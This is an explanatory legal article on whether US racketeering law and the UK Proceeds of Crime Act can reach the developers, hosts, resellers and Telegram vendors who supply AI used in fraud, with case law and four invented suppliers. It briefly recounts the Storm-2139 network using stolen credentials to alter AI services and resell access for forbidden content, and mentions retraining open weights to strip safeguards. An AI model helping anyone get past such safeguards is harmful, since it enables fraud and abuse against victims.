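# Can racketeering and proceeds-of-crime law reach the suppliers of AI used in fraud?

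## How fraud operations obtain AI, and what racketeering and proceeds-of-crime laws punish

Racketeering laws punish people who run an organization through repeated crime. Proceeds-of-crime laws punish people who handle the money that crime brings in, and allow the state to take it from them. Legislators designed both kinds of law to fight organized crime, where the people who profit often don't commit the offense themselves. In the United States, the main racketeering law is the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970 (RICO), and many states have their own versions. The United Kingdom has no close counterpart to RICO and relies on the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 (POCA) to target the money.

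Fraud operations now use AI models to write their messages, build their fake websites and imitate faces and voices. They mostly buy, rent or steal access to models that somebody else made, so there is usually a supplier, which may be the model's developer, a host that runs it or a reseller of access to it. Racketeering and proceeds-of-crime laws plainly cover the fraudsters, but it is much less clear whether they also cover the supplier. That depends on what the supplier did for the operation, what it knew and what money it took.

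### Who supplies the AI, and what they can see

The developer of a general-purpose model usually sells access through its own website or through an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can see the account, payment details, prompts and outputs. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practicing lawyers, calls such a developer an "operator" because it can control the model's conduct and monitor its users. But the developer can't see what happens to the output afterwards, and a polite reminder about an unpaid road toll looks the same whether a toll company or a scammer asked for it. Developers do sometimes link their models to fraud. Google found that Outsider, a phishing-as-a-service operation that rents out ready-made kits for fake websites and scam messages,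 was misusing its Gemini model, and sued it under RICO in June 2026, according to Yona's *Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals*.

A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People can then download the weights, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer sees almost nothing of how they use it, since it doesn't receive their prompts, and it can't cut them off by closing an account.

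Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which hosts provide. A host that runs the model and charges by use can log prompts, much as a developer can. A host that only rents out the machines typically sees a customer's name, payment method and traffic volume, and learns about fraud when a victim, a bank or a security firm complains.

Authorized resellers buy access from a developer and resell it, often inside their own product. Just Security calls them "integrators", and its examples include a software platform that uses an outside model to summarize documents. The reseller knows its customers, but the developer may see only the reseller's account, which mixes requests from thousands of people. If the reseller doesn't check its customers' identities, probably nobody does.

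Stolen access complicates matters further. The best-documented case is the network Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139, described in its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. Members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts at several AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do, then resold the access with detailed instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them (often in tiers of service and price), and users. Someone informing on the group told Microsoft's lawyers by email that one of its relay servers had more than 3,500 users. Storm-2139's customers made sexual images of celebrities rather than scams, but the same method works whatever the buyer wants to generate. To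 the developer, such traffic looks like a paying customer whose usage has jumped.

The last group of suppliers makes purpose-built tools, meaning software made or adapted for committing fraud. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes this market. Chinese-language vendors, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, sell face-swap software, voice cloning and language models alongside lists of potential targets, bulk social media accounts and money laundering. "Guarantee services" such as Huione and Xinbi carry the vendors' advertisements and hold buyers' payments in escrow, and buyers leave ratings and reviews. Many vendors advertise in thinly veiled code words. Asia Times reports that some Chinese criminal Telegram groups have more than 300,000 members, and that buyers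 pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. The UK's National Assessment Centre (2026) also found criminals renting and selling phishing kits, identity-document generators and tutorials through Telegram and dark web marketplaces.

A seller in those groups may never learn a customer's real name but knows what the customer does for a living, which a general-purpose developer mostly has to guess.

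A single fraud can also involve several of these suppliers. For example, a scam text may come from a kit whose maker bought access to a developer's model from a reseller using a stolen key. Each company or person in that chain supplied the AI, but they differed in how much of the fraud they could see.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition with a section on AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and romance and similar confidence scams for $19 million. Another $30 million comes from business email compromise, in which a scammer typically poses as an executive or business partner to get a payment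 redirected.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" based solely on whether the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Victims who never suspected that a voice was cloned don't mention cloning, and the FBI says that many don't realize how far AI may be involved. However, someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading bot" would presumably mention AI whether or not the scammer used any. The total also includes 1,764 extortion complaints and 763 about harassment or stalking. The undercount is probably much larger than the overcount, but the FBI's report doesn't measure either.

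British figures have the same weakness. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in 2025-26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, with losses of £9.6 million, up from 193 reports and £1.2 million the year before. Some of the increase in reports may reflect victims getting better at recognizing AI. The losses are still far smaller than the £879.8 million that all investment fraud cost UK victims in calendar 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

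The Consumer Federation of America estimates US losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, out of $148 billion for all online scams and crimes, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate looks like the FBI count scaled up to include unreported crimes. If so, it doesn't correct for victims who reported the fraud but never noticed the AI.

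Burns Koven compared scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had paid AI vendors with scams that showed no such payments. Those with payments took in $3.2 million per operation on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken in by the others. INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", which may well be the same figure. This is a correlation. Bigger and better-run operations can afford more tools, and they would earn more than small ones anyway. Burns Koven's figure for phishing kits has the same problem. Scams that used the kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and it is hard to believe that the kits accounted for the whole difference. The comparison group for AI surely contains AI users too, because many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels.

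These totals also don't connect losses to suppliers, which is a bigger problem for a court. The FBI's tables sort AI complaints by type of crime, not by whose model the scammer used, so a prosecutor or victim has to establish that link case by case.

### The laws

RICO's most used provision makes it a crime to conduct the affairs of an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering activity. An enterprise can be a company, a gang or an informal group of people acting together. Racketeering activity means any of the offenses listed in the statute, known as predicate offenses. The most important here is wire fraud, which means using interstate or international electronic communications in a scheme to defraud and covers almost any online scam. Money laundering is also listed. A pattern requires at least two related predicate offenses, within ten years of each other, that amount to or threaten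 continued criminal activity. A phishing operation that sends thousands of messages a week will nearly always meet that definition, so most of the argument in a case against a supplier will be about the supplier's own role. Conspiring to violate RICO is a separate crime. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years in prison, and a convicted defendant also forfeits the proceeds of the racketeering.

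RICO also allows civil suits, which require no prosecutor or earlier conviction. Anyone whose "business or property" is injured by a violation can sue in federal court for three times the damages plus attorney's fees. This is why companies such as Google can bring racketeering cases.

More than half of US states have their own racketeering statutes, often called "little RICO" acts. These follow the federal design but differ in which crimes count as predicate offenses, how much of an enterprise is required, and who may sue and for how much. A supplier that the federal statute doesn't cover could therefore still be covered by a state one. State attorneys general and local prosecutors can bring cases under these statutes without waiting for federal prosecutors to act.

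POCA's main offenses involve criminal property, meaning a benefit from crime that the accused knows or suspects to be one. It is an offense to conceal or move criminal property, to take part in an arrangement that helps someone else keep or control it, or to acquire, use or possess it. Each offense carries up to 14 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove an enterprise or a pattern. POCA also lets courts confiscate a convicted person's gains, and lets the authorities recover the proceeds of crime through civil proceedings without a conviction. An AI supplier's risk under POCA comes from the subscription fee, because a fraudster who pays it out of a victim's savings may be handing over criminal property. Supplying the tool itself falls under other UK laws such as the Fraud Act 2006, which prosecutors used against the creator of LabHost, a phishing-as-a-service platform.

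### From purpose down to suspicion

All of these laws depend on the state of mind of the accused, and they do not all demand the same one. It helps to picture them as a ladder. Take a supplier with one customer who is running an investment scam:

- Purpose is at the top. The supplier wants the scam to work, perhaps because it takes a cut, and acts to help it along.
- With knowledge, the supplier is aware that the customer is defrauding people. It may not care either way.
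- With willful blindness, the supplier believes that the customer is probably a fraudster and deliberately avoids finding out, say by telling staff not to open the complaints. US law treats this as knowledge.
- Suspicion is the lowest rung. In POCA it means thinking that there is a possibility, more than fanciful, that the relevant facts exist. The supplier needn't think fraud likely.

Carelessness is not one of these mental states. A supplier that never thought about its customers may have been negligent, but it did not suspect anything.

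US criminal law generally sets a high bar for convicting those who help a crime. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act and the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, while conspiracy requires knowingly joining an agreement with the intent that someone carry out the crime. Knowledge plus indifference is generally not enough. POCA's money-laundering offenses set a much lower bar, since suspicion is enough. The US test also usually concerns the supplier's state of mind about the fraud, while POCA's concerns its state of mind about the money. One complaint in a support inbox could fall far short of what a US prosecutor needs but still make it legally risky for a British company to accept the next payment.

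### Four invented suppliers

The four suppliers below are invented to test each rule. Each has at least one customer who uses the AI it supplies to defraud real people.

1. The Telegram seller offers a package of face-swap software and chat scripts for $200 a month. It advertises in scammers' Telegram groups and provides customer support.
2. The reseller offers cheap access to well-known models without identity checks. Some of that access runs through stolen keys.
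3. The host receives 40 abuse reports about one customer in three months, and keeps the account.
4. The developer makes a general-purpose model. It bans fraud in its terms of use and monitors for it, but takes a month to close an account that its monitoring has flagged.

The Telegram seller's state of mind is probably easy to prove. Its role in any particular fraud is less clear, because it may have hundreds of subscribers who have never heard of one another.

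The reseller wrongs the account owners by selling stolen keys, whatever the buyers do with them. That wrong is separate from taking part in a buyer's romance scam, which the reseller may know nothing about.

For the host, a lot depends on what the 40 reports contain. Forty automated notices with no detail would be weak evidence, but a few bank reports that name victims and include screenshots would be hard to explain away.

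What the developer did during that month needs the same scrutiny. An alert left unread in a queue suggests understaffing. But if a reviewer read the alert and agreed that the account was a scammer's, and the developer kept billing it, then the developer knew it was serving a scammer, and its ban on fraud would be a weak defense.

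## When an AI supplier counts as part of a racketeering enterprise

Section 1962(c) of Title 18 of the US Code is the RICO provision on conducting an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering. The Congressional Research Service's *RICO* (2025) explains that, besides the enterprise, the conduct and the pattern, the defendant must work for the enterprise or be associated with it, and the enterprise must affect interstate or foreign commerce, which nearly every online fraud does. A prosecutor must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, so the charge fails if the supplier defeats any one of them. Suppliers have good defenses to section 1962(c) but much weaker ones to a conspiracy charge under section 1962(d).

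### What makes a group an enterprise

Scam crews rarely register a company to run their scams, so prosecutors usually rely on the part of the "enterprise" definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* that covers any "group of individuals associated in fact". The Justice Department says such a group can include companies, so a supplier isn't excluded just because it is a company.

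Until *United States v. Turkette* (1981), it was unclear whether a purely criminal gang counted as an enterprise under RICO. Prosecutors had charged Turkette and 12 others over a group that allegedly sold drugs, burned buildings, defrauded insurers and bribed police officers. Turkette argued that Congress had passed RICO only to protect legitimate businesses from infiltration, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that RICO covers purely criminal groups too. It also held that the enterprise and the pattern of crimes are separate elements, so prosecutors must prove that the members "function as a continuing unit" as well as proving the crimes, although the same evidence can sometimes prove both.

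The Supreme Court decided how much organization a racketeering enterprise needs in *Boyle v. United States* (2009). The case involved a loosely organized group that stole from banks' night-deposit boxes. Before a theft, the participants met, gathered tools, and decided who would drive and who would keep watch. They seem to have had no leader and no long-term plan. Seven of the nine justices held that this was enough. A group needs a purpose, relationships among its members, and enough longevity to pursue the purpose. It doesn't need a hierarchy, a name, regular meetings or fixed roles, and it can be inactive for periods between crimes. By that standard, most scam crews are enterprises. A romance scam crew in which one person writes the chats, another makes the face-swapped video calls and a third moves the money would easily qualify.

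The need for relationships does help suppliers, however. In *Boyle*, the justices reasoned that an association requires "both interpersonal relationships and a common interest". Suppose that 300 scammers rent the same phishing kit. Each has a relationship with the vendor but none with the other scammers, and some may be competing for the same victims, so the customers don't form a group. *Boyle* didn't involve a shared vendor, but this seems a fairly safe inference from the Court's reasoning. Prosecutors would have to treat the kit's customers as separate operations and prove the vendor's part in at least one of them.

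Prosecutors could avoid this problem by naming a different group as the enterprise. The vendor's own business can be the enterprise if the vendor has partners or staff. The Telegram markets that Burns Koven described to the Senate might also qualify. The guarantee services, tool vendors and launderers there all deal with one another and earn money from fraud, so they are much closer to a continuing unit than 300 strangers with the same software. It would still be doubtful whether an ordinary buyer who leaves a five-star review counts as a member.

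### A supplier can't be its own enterprise

Courts read section 1962(c) of RICO as requiring two different entities, a person and an enterprise. In *Cedric Kushner Promotions v. King* (2001), a boxing promoter sued a rival, Don King, for allegedly running Don King Productions through fraud. King was the company's president and only shareholder. The lower courts dismissed the suit on the ground that King, acting as an employee, was part of the company and so couldn't be a separate "person". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an owner and his company are separate enough for RICO because incorporation makes them legally distinct.

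This makes it easier to sue an executive than the company. The Court contrasted King's case with two appeals-court decisions in which banks had won. In *Riverwoods* (1994), the defendant was a corporation and the alleged enterprise was the same corporation with all its employees and agents. In *Anatian* (1999), the same bank was both the defendant and the alleged enterprise. A plaintiff who named an AI developer as the defendant and "the developer and its staff" as the enterprise would lose for the same reason. The plaintiff would instead have to sue an executive for running the developer through fraud, or name a customer's scam operation as the enterprise and show that the developer helped to direct it.

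Section 1962(a), in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, bars people from investing racketeering income in an enterprise, and it avoids this rule because the person and the enterprise can be the same. But it applies only to someone who took part in the racketeering as a principal, which includes aiding and abetting it. A company that puts scammers' subscription fees back into its business therefore falls outside the section if its only involvement in the racketeering was collecting them.

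### Taking part in directing the fraud

The element that protects suppliers most is RICO's requirement that a defendant "participate" in conducting an enterprise's affairs. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have "some part in directing" those affairs, which is the operation-or-management test. The case concerned a farming cooperative whose auditors, Arthur Young, had worked on the valuation of a gasohol plant in its yearly accounts. After the cooperative went bankrupt, people who held its notes sued under RICO. The Court ruled for the auditors by seven votes to two, because failing to tell the cooperative's board that the plant needed a different valuation didn't amount to running the cooperative.

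The Court said that outsiders with no official position can still be liable if they help to run the enterprise. It also said that lower-ranking participants help to operate an enterprise when they act under the direction of its upper management. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering insiders who have broad discretion in carrying out their instructions. An employee of a scam compound who runs chatbots all day, choosing when to press each victim, could be liable under section 1962(c), while an outside company whose model wrote every word could escape liability. Liability under that section depends on who helps to run the enterprise, so this result is odd if the aim is to punish people according to how much they contributed.

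Thomas (2012), in *How Does One Operate or Manage an Enterprise?*, found that lower courts had applied the *Reves* operation-or-management test inconsistently and that the Supreme Court had never fully defined it. Madel, in *The Modern RICO Enterprise*, observed that several courts had used *Reves* to clear outside accountants and lawyers, but argued that the ruling had not exempted any kind of defendant from liability.

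Quimbee's *United States v. Zichettello*, a summary for law students, describes a case in which the test protected people who were closely involved in the wrongdoing. Two of the defendants were partners in a law firm that had received millions in fees from a New York transit police union in exchange for kickbacks. Another was an insurance broker who had been the union's labor negotiator. The district court dismissed the section 1962(c) charges against them, and even against a former president of the union, because they hadn't operated or managed the enterprise. But the conspiracy charges went to trial and ended in convictions. The four appealed, arguing that *Reves* should protect them from those charges too.

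None of these cases concerned software. A developer that sells the same model to everyone seems closest to the auditors in *Reves*, since it provides something the operation uses but has no say in how the operation runs. This would be true even if the scam couldn't work without the model. A vendor is more likely to count as part of the enterprise if it makes decisions that the scammers would otherwise make, such as whom to target or how much to ask for. The owner of a phishing-as-a-service platform, for instance, might decide which bank to imitate next month and push the new pages to every subscriber. A court could reasonably see that as directing part of each subscriber's fraud. Taking a percentage of the proceeds would be useful evidence of control but wouldn't amount to control by itself.

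AI agents make the question harder because they can choose on their own which victim to pursue and when to ask for money. The agent can't be the defendant, since the statute defines a person as an individual or entity that can hold an interest in property. A prosecutor might argue that the supplier directed the fraud through its agent. If the agent is general-purpose, though, the scammer who gave it the goal probably did the directing. The argument is stronger against the maker of a purpose-built tool, who chose the goal and wrote the tactics into the product.

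### Which crimes make a pattern

RICO doesn't create a new type of fraud. It increases the consequences of crimes that other laws already define, and the list of them in section 1961 runs from murder to trafficking in contraband cigarettes. These are the ones that fit AI-enabled fraud best:

| Predicate offense | Example |
|---|---|
| Wire fraud (section 1343) | A scammer uses generated messages to persuade someone in another state to pay into a fake investment |
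| Financial institution fraud (section 1344) | A scammer with a cloned voice persuades a bank to release a customer's money |
| Fraud with identification documents (section 1028) | A vendor sells computer-made driver's licenses for opening accounts |
| Fraud with access devices (section 1029) | A reseller trades in stolen card numbers or, probably, stolen keys to AI accounts |
| Money laundering (sections 1956 and 1957) | A crew member moves victims' payments through a chain of wallets to hide where they came from |
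| Illegal money transmitting (section 1960) | An unlicensed exchange turns the crew's cryptocurrency into cash |

Each electronic message in a wire-fraud scheme can be a separate offense.

Computer hacking is mostly missing from RICO's list of predicate crimes. Section 1030, the main federal hacking law, is included only through a cross-reference to terrorism offenses. The Congressional Research Service lists just two of its provisions as predicates, one protecting national security information and the other covering certain kinds of serious damage to computers. Using a stolen key to enter somebody's AI account may well be a crime under the rest of section 1030, but that doesn't make it a RICO predicate. A prosecutor would have to present it as access-device fraud, with the key as the device, or as wire fraud, on the theory that the thief tricked the developer into providing a paid service.

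To violate section 1962(c), the supplier must also be responsible for at least two predicate offenses, either by committing them or by aiding someone who did. It isn't responsible for a customer's fraudulent messages, even thousands of them, just because its model generated them.

The offenses must then form a pattern. In *H. J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1989), telephone customers accused the company of bribing state regulators between 1980 and 1986 to approve high rates, using cash, meals, tickets and talk of future jobs. The lower courts dismissed the case because the alleged bribes all belonged to one scheme. The Supreme Court revived it, saying that a single scheme could show continuity. The Court also said that offenses are related if, for example, they have similar victims or methods.

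Offenses that have stopped must have gone on for a substantial period. The Court ruled out "a few weeks or months", and the Congressional Research Service reports that lower courts have been reluctant to accept anything under a year. Offenses that threaten to continue can qualify much sooner. The Court gave the example of a hoodlum who sells shopkeepers "insurance" against broken windows and tells them he will return every month for the premium. Even if he has collected only a few payments, he has threatened to repeat the offense. Offenses also threaten to continue when they are a regular way of doing business, whether for a criminal gang or a legitimate company.

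A scam crew that police shut down after ten weeks can therefore still have committed a pattern of offenses, since it existed to commit fraud and would presumably have carried on. Legitimate companies have a stronger defense. In *Reich v. Lopez* (2017), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, the Second Circuit said that a company in the energy business is not a drug ring, and cited an earlier ruling that there is no open-ended threat when the crimes further something that isn't inherently unlawful. The Fourth Circuit has said, in a passage that Mondaq quotes, that the pattern requirement exists to keep ordinary commercial fraud out of RICO, and that courts should consider a scheme's scale, duration and number of victims. An AI-assisted operation with thousands of victims would satisfy any of those measures. The boundary remains uncertain, however. The justices in *H. J. Inc.* allowed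 that "RICO may be a poorly drafted statute" and said that they couldn't fix the boundary in advance.

### Agreeing to help

Section 1962(d), RICO's conspiracy provision, reaches many of the people whom the operation-or-management test excludes from section 1962(c). The leading case, *Salinas v. United States* (1997), involved a deputy who knew that a prisoner was paying the sheriff for private visits and who helped with the arrangement. According to the Third Circuit's *Smith v. Berg* (2001), the jury acquitted the deputy under section 1962(c), because he hadn't committed the predicate offenses himself, but convicted him of conspiracy. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. A conspirator must intend to further a plan that would violate RICO if completed, but he needn't agree to carry out every part of it himself. If some conspirators are to commit the crime and others are to provide support,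 all are equally guilty. Unlike the general federal conspiracy law, section 1962(d) doesn't require prosecutors to prove that anyone took a concrete step towards the crime.

*Salinas* concerned who has to commit the predicate offenses, so defendants could still argue that a conspirator must at least have agreed to help run the enterprise, because otherwise the conspiracy provision would undo *Reves*. The Third Circuit rejected that argument in a case about companies that provided services to a fraudster. John Berg allegedly lured people in Philadelphia into buying homes they couldn't afford, with false promises of tax abatements and mortgage credits. The buyers also sued the mortgage lenders and title insurers. They claimed that these companies had let Berg take over much of their normal work at settlements, recorded false information and granted mortgages to people they knew to be unqualified,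 but not that the companies had committed any predicate offense or managed anything.

The judges held that this was enough for the case to proceed. A defendant is liable for knowingly agreeing to facilitate a scheme in which someone, not necessarily the defendant, operates or manages a RICO enterprise. The court thereby abandoned a distinction it had drawn six years earlier between conspiring to run an enterprise and conspiring with someone who runs one. It counted four other federal appeals courts that had refused to apply the *Reves* test to conspiracy, with only the Ninth Circuit suggesting otherwise at the time. One of the four was the Second Circuit, whose 1995 ruling worked against the lawyers and broker in *Zichettello*.

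The companies objected that this would make criminals of people who "merely provide services". The judges replied that liability would arise only from services "purposefully and knowingly directed at facilitating" a pattern of racketeering. The allegations about Berg suggest that this means changing how a business works to suit the scheme, as his lenders and insurers allegedly did, rather than just selling its usual products. An AI supplier would do something similar if it switched off a safeguard for a customer it knew to be a scammer, or moved that customer to a new account after a ban. The Justice Department's *Four Individuals Plead Guilty to RICO Conspiracy Involving “Bulletproof Hosting” for Cybercriminals* (2021) describes how four members of a hosting business pleaded guilty after doing much the same with servers.

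There must still be an agreement, and the supplier must know what it is agreeing to, which is often the hardest thing to prove. In some circuits, prosecutors must also show that the enterprise existed. A supplier that joins a conspiracy is liable for any foreseeable crimes the others commit to further the scheme, until the scheme ends or the supplier withdraws. Withdrawal generally takes an affirmative step, such as going to the authorities or telling the other conspirators. Letting a subscription lapse without saying anything might not count, so a supplier that wants to withdraw would be safer closing the account and telling the customer why.

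### Where the case against each supplier fails

The Telegram seller doesn't run anybody else's scam, so a section 1962(c) charge that treats a customer's crew as the enterprise fails the operation-or-management test. Charging the seller's own business as the enterprise avoids this problem. But the enterprise must be separate from the seller, so the business must be a company or include someone else, such as a partner who writes the chat scripts. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the seller aided at least two frauds. Continuity would be easy to show because customers pay $200 every month for the scam software, much like the hoodlum's premium.

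Conspiracy is the better charge against this seller, because advertising to scammers and then helping them use the product is strong evidence of an agreement to facilitate fraud. It is harder to tie the seller to a particular enterprise, since most subscribers are known only by username and some will be working alone. A lone scammer can't violate section 1962(c) by running an enterprise with no other members, so there may be no violation for the seller to conspire in. A single support chat with a member of an identifiable crew would help the prosecutor more than a list of 300 customers.

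The reseller is the only one of the four that may have committed predicate offenses without its customers' help. If stolen keys count as access devices, selling them week after week could form a pattern, and the reseller certainly directs its own business. If it also had a registered company or a few accomplices to make up an enterprise, every element of section 1962(c) could be present. But that case would be about the theft of computing services, and the victims would be the account holders and perhaps the developer. A case over the romance scams and fake investments that customers ran with the stolen access fails on both provisions. The reseller had no part in directing those frauds and, having asked its customers nothing, probably had no agreement with them about fraud.

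A case against the host could easily establish the enterprise, if the customer is a crew, and the pattern, if the crew meant to carry on beyond the three months of complaints. The host is also plainly separate from its customer. The section 1962(c) charge fails because renting out machines, even to a customer the host has good reason to suspect, isn't directing what the customer does with them. The conspiracy charge requires an agreement, and keeping the account open after 40 abuse reports is weak evidence of one because it is only a failure to act. The evidence would be much stronger if the host had responded to the reports by warning the customer, or had moved the customer's sites to addresses that nobody had complained about yet.

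The developer has the strongest position. It can't be both defendant and enterprise, it doesn't direct its customers' operations, and fraud isn't its regular way of doing business. On conspiracy, it can point to a ban on fraud, a monitoring system and an account it eventually closed. Even if it kept billing a customer it knew was a scammer, a prosecutor would need more evidence that it had agreed to help, such as a manager's message asking to keep the account open because the customer was spending so much.

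## What an AI supplier must know or intend under US law

A person commits wire fraud only if they intend to deceive somebody and get money or property that way. A scammer who has a chatbot write a message from a fake bank intends both. The company that runs the chatbot usually intends neither, and the scammer's intent doesn't become the company's just because its model wrote the message.

Prosecutors can charge the supplier with conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit the fraud, or with aiding and abetting, which requires deliberate help. Both also matter under RICO, since acts of aiding fraud can count as the predicate offenses and section 1962(d) punishes conspiracy. The supplier needn't send any scam messages itself. The Supreme Court's main modern decision on aiding and abetting, *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), cited an earlier conviction for abetting mail fraud, the postal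 counterpart of wire fraud. The defendant in that earlier case had mailed nothing, but he had helped with the deception and knew that his partner would handle the mailing.

### Selling to known criminals

The suppliers in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. A jury convicted five of them of conspiring with the distillers. Some evidence suggested that they knew what their customers were doing. Sales rose while the stills were running, one man had registered his yeast company in a cousin's name, and another had refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". An appeals court threw out the convictions and the Supreme Court agreed, because the evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew their customers would distill illegally. It did not show that they knew the distillers were conspiring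 with one another, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists.

The ruling is narrower than it looks because the government had conceded that the sales alone didn't amount to an agreement between seller and buyer, and it hadn't charged the suppliers with aiding the distilling itself.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company argued that *Falcone* protected anyone who made a legal sale to a known criminal. The company sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. By late 1939 it was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, over 300 times the average doctor's use after adjusting for tablet strength. It offered 50% discounts on narcotics and sent Tate a red sticker suggesting that he order ahead. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using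 it as a source. About 27% of the 204 doctors convicted were the company's customers, even though more than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics to doctors.

The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate, even though its staff had never met him. The Court relied heavily on the nature of the product. Morphine was legally restricted and lawful demand for it was small, so a huge order was strong evidence that the seller knew about a crime, whereas a large order for ordinary goods such as sugar or cans proves little. Discounts and sales pressure then showed that the company wanted the illegal trade to grow. The company also had a "stake in the venture", because it knew that it could profit from that trade only by encouraging Tate's crimes. But the Court accepted in a footnote that a seller might have fairly broad immunity for continuing to sell to a known wrongdoer if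 it did nothing to stimulate the sales.

Access to a general-purpose model is closer to sugar than to morphine, because anyone can lawfully buy it and a customer who suddenly uses ten times as much may have launched a popular app. A kit that copies a bank's login page isn't restricted as morphine was, since nobody needs a license to sell one, but it has hardly any lawful buyers. The Court made a similar point about machine guns, saying that their normal private customers are gangsters.

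The idea of a supplier's stake in the crime is harder to apply to AI. A developer that charges by use earns more as a customer's scam grows, but it also earns more when any other customer's use grows. The comparison with Direct Sales would hold only if the developer knew that the extra money came from fraud and tried to get more of it.

### Helping on purpose

Aiding and abetting requires no agreement. Justus Rosemond went to a park with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer ran off with the drugs, and one of the three sellers fired a handgun at him. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of an armed drug offense even if the shooter was one of the others. In *Rosemond*, the Court considered how much of the crime a helper's affirmative act and intent must cover.

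The act can be small and can help with just one part of the crime, so selling a scammer access to a model would easily qualify. The intent has to cover the whole crime. Someone who actively takes part in a criminal scheme, knowing what it involves, counts as intending it even if he has misgivings. But he must know what it involves early enough to be able to walk away. The trial judge hadn't told the jury this, so the Court set aside the judgment.

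The effect of the timing rule on an AI developer depends on whether it runs the model itself or publishes the weights. A developer that runs its own model provides a new service with every request, so if it learns about a fraud in March, it can still aid the fraud in April. If a developer instead published the weights in January, learning in March that scammers had downloaded them would not make the release a crime, because the release was its last act.

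When the Court inferred intent from knowledge in *Rosemond*, it was describing people who had joined the criminal scheme, such as the driver in an armed robbery. That inference may not extend to every supplier who knows about a fraud and keeps selling, because the Court has treated ordinary sellers more leniently in its recent decisions on guns and online services.

### Choosing not to know

A supplier can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. The Supreme Court set out the test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha had copied a French firm's fryer, choosing a model sold in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the product was a copy. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling to an American retailer.

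The justices drew the test from criminal law. It requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha did both. Someone who knows of a substantial risk and carries on without taking such steps is only reckless.

A reseller that has never asked for identification probably isn't willfully blind, since it may be saving money or have customers who value privacy. But if a reseller stops checking identification in the same week that its staff report a run of scammers, a jury could infer that it didn't want to know. A jury could infer the same about a host that switches off its logs after a bank complains. Even then, willful blindness only stands in for knowledge, and the prosecutor must still prove an agreement or an intent to help.

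### Services that anyone can use

Three recent Supreme Court decisions deal with businesses that served wrongdoers alongside millions of other people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies for aiding and abetting it. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their sites to recruit and raise money, but didn't do enough to remove them. The Court ordered the suit dismissed. It found that the companies had an "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" relationship with ISIS, the same as with their other users.

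The Court built on this in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, claiming that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court unanimously ruled for the gun makers. Mexico hadn't identified the dealers or any particular illegal sale, and the makers sold to everyone on the same terms through independent distributors. Mexico also complained about marketing, including a pistol called "El Jefe", but the Court said Spanish names might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A merchant who knows that some customers will misuse a product becomes liable only by taking steps to promote the crime. A merchant can aid a whole category of crimes without identifying each one, but only if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

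The latest decision, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), appears to be the least helpful of the three to anyone suing an AI supplier. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, received 163,148 notices from music companies about connections used to share music illegally. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, but in that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court overturned the verdict, holding that knowing about infringers and failing to remove them isn't enough to make a provider liable for contributing to their infringement. The provider must intend people to use its service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service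 to it.

These were all civil suits, and none was about fraud. *Smith & Wesson* applies most directly to a criminal fraud case. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes, and Mexico could get around it only by showing that the gun makers had broken the law themselves. The justices therefore applied the federal criminal law on aiding and abetting, which also covers wire fraud, and relied on *Taamneh* to explain it. Mexico lost at the pleading stage, where it only had to make its claims plausible. Prosecutors must prove theirs beyond a reasonable doubt, although they can use search warrants and witnesses to get evidence that Mexico didn't have.

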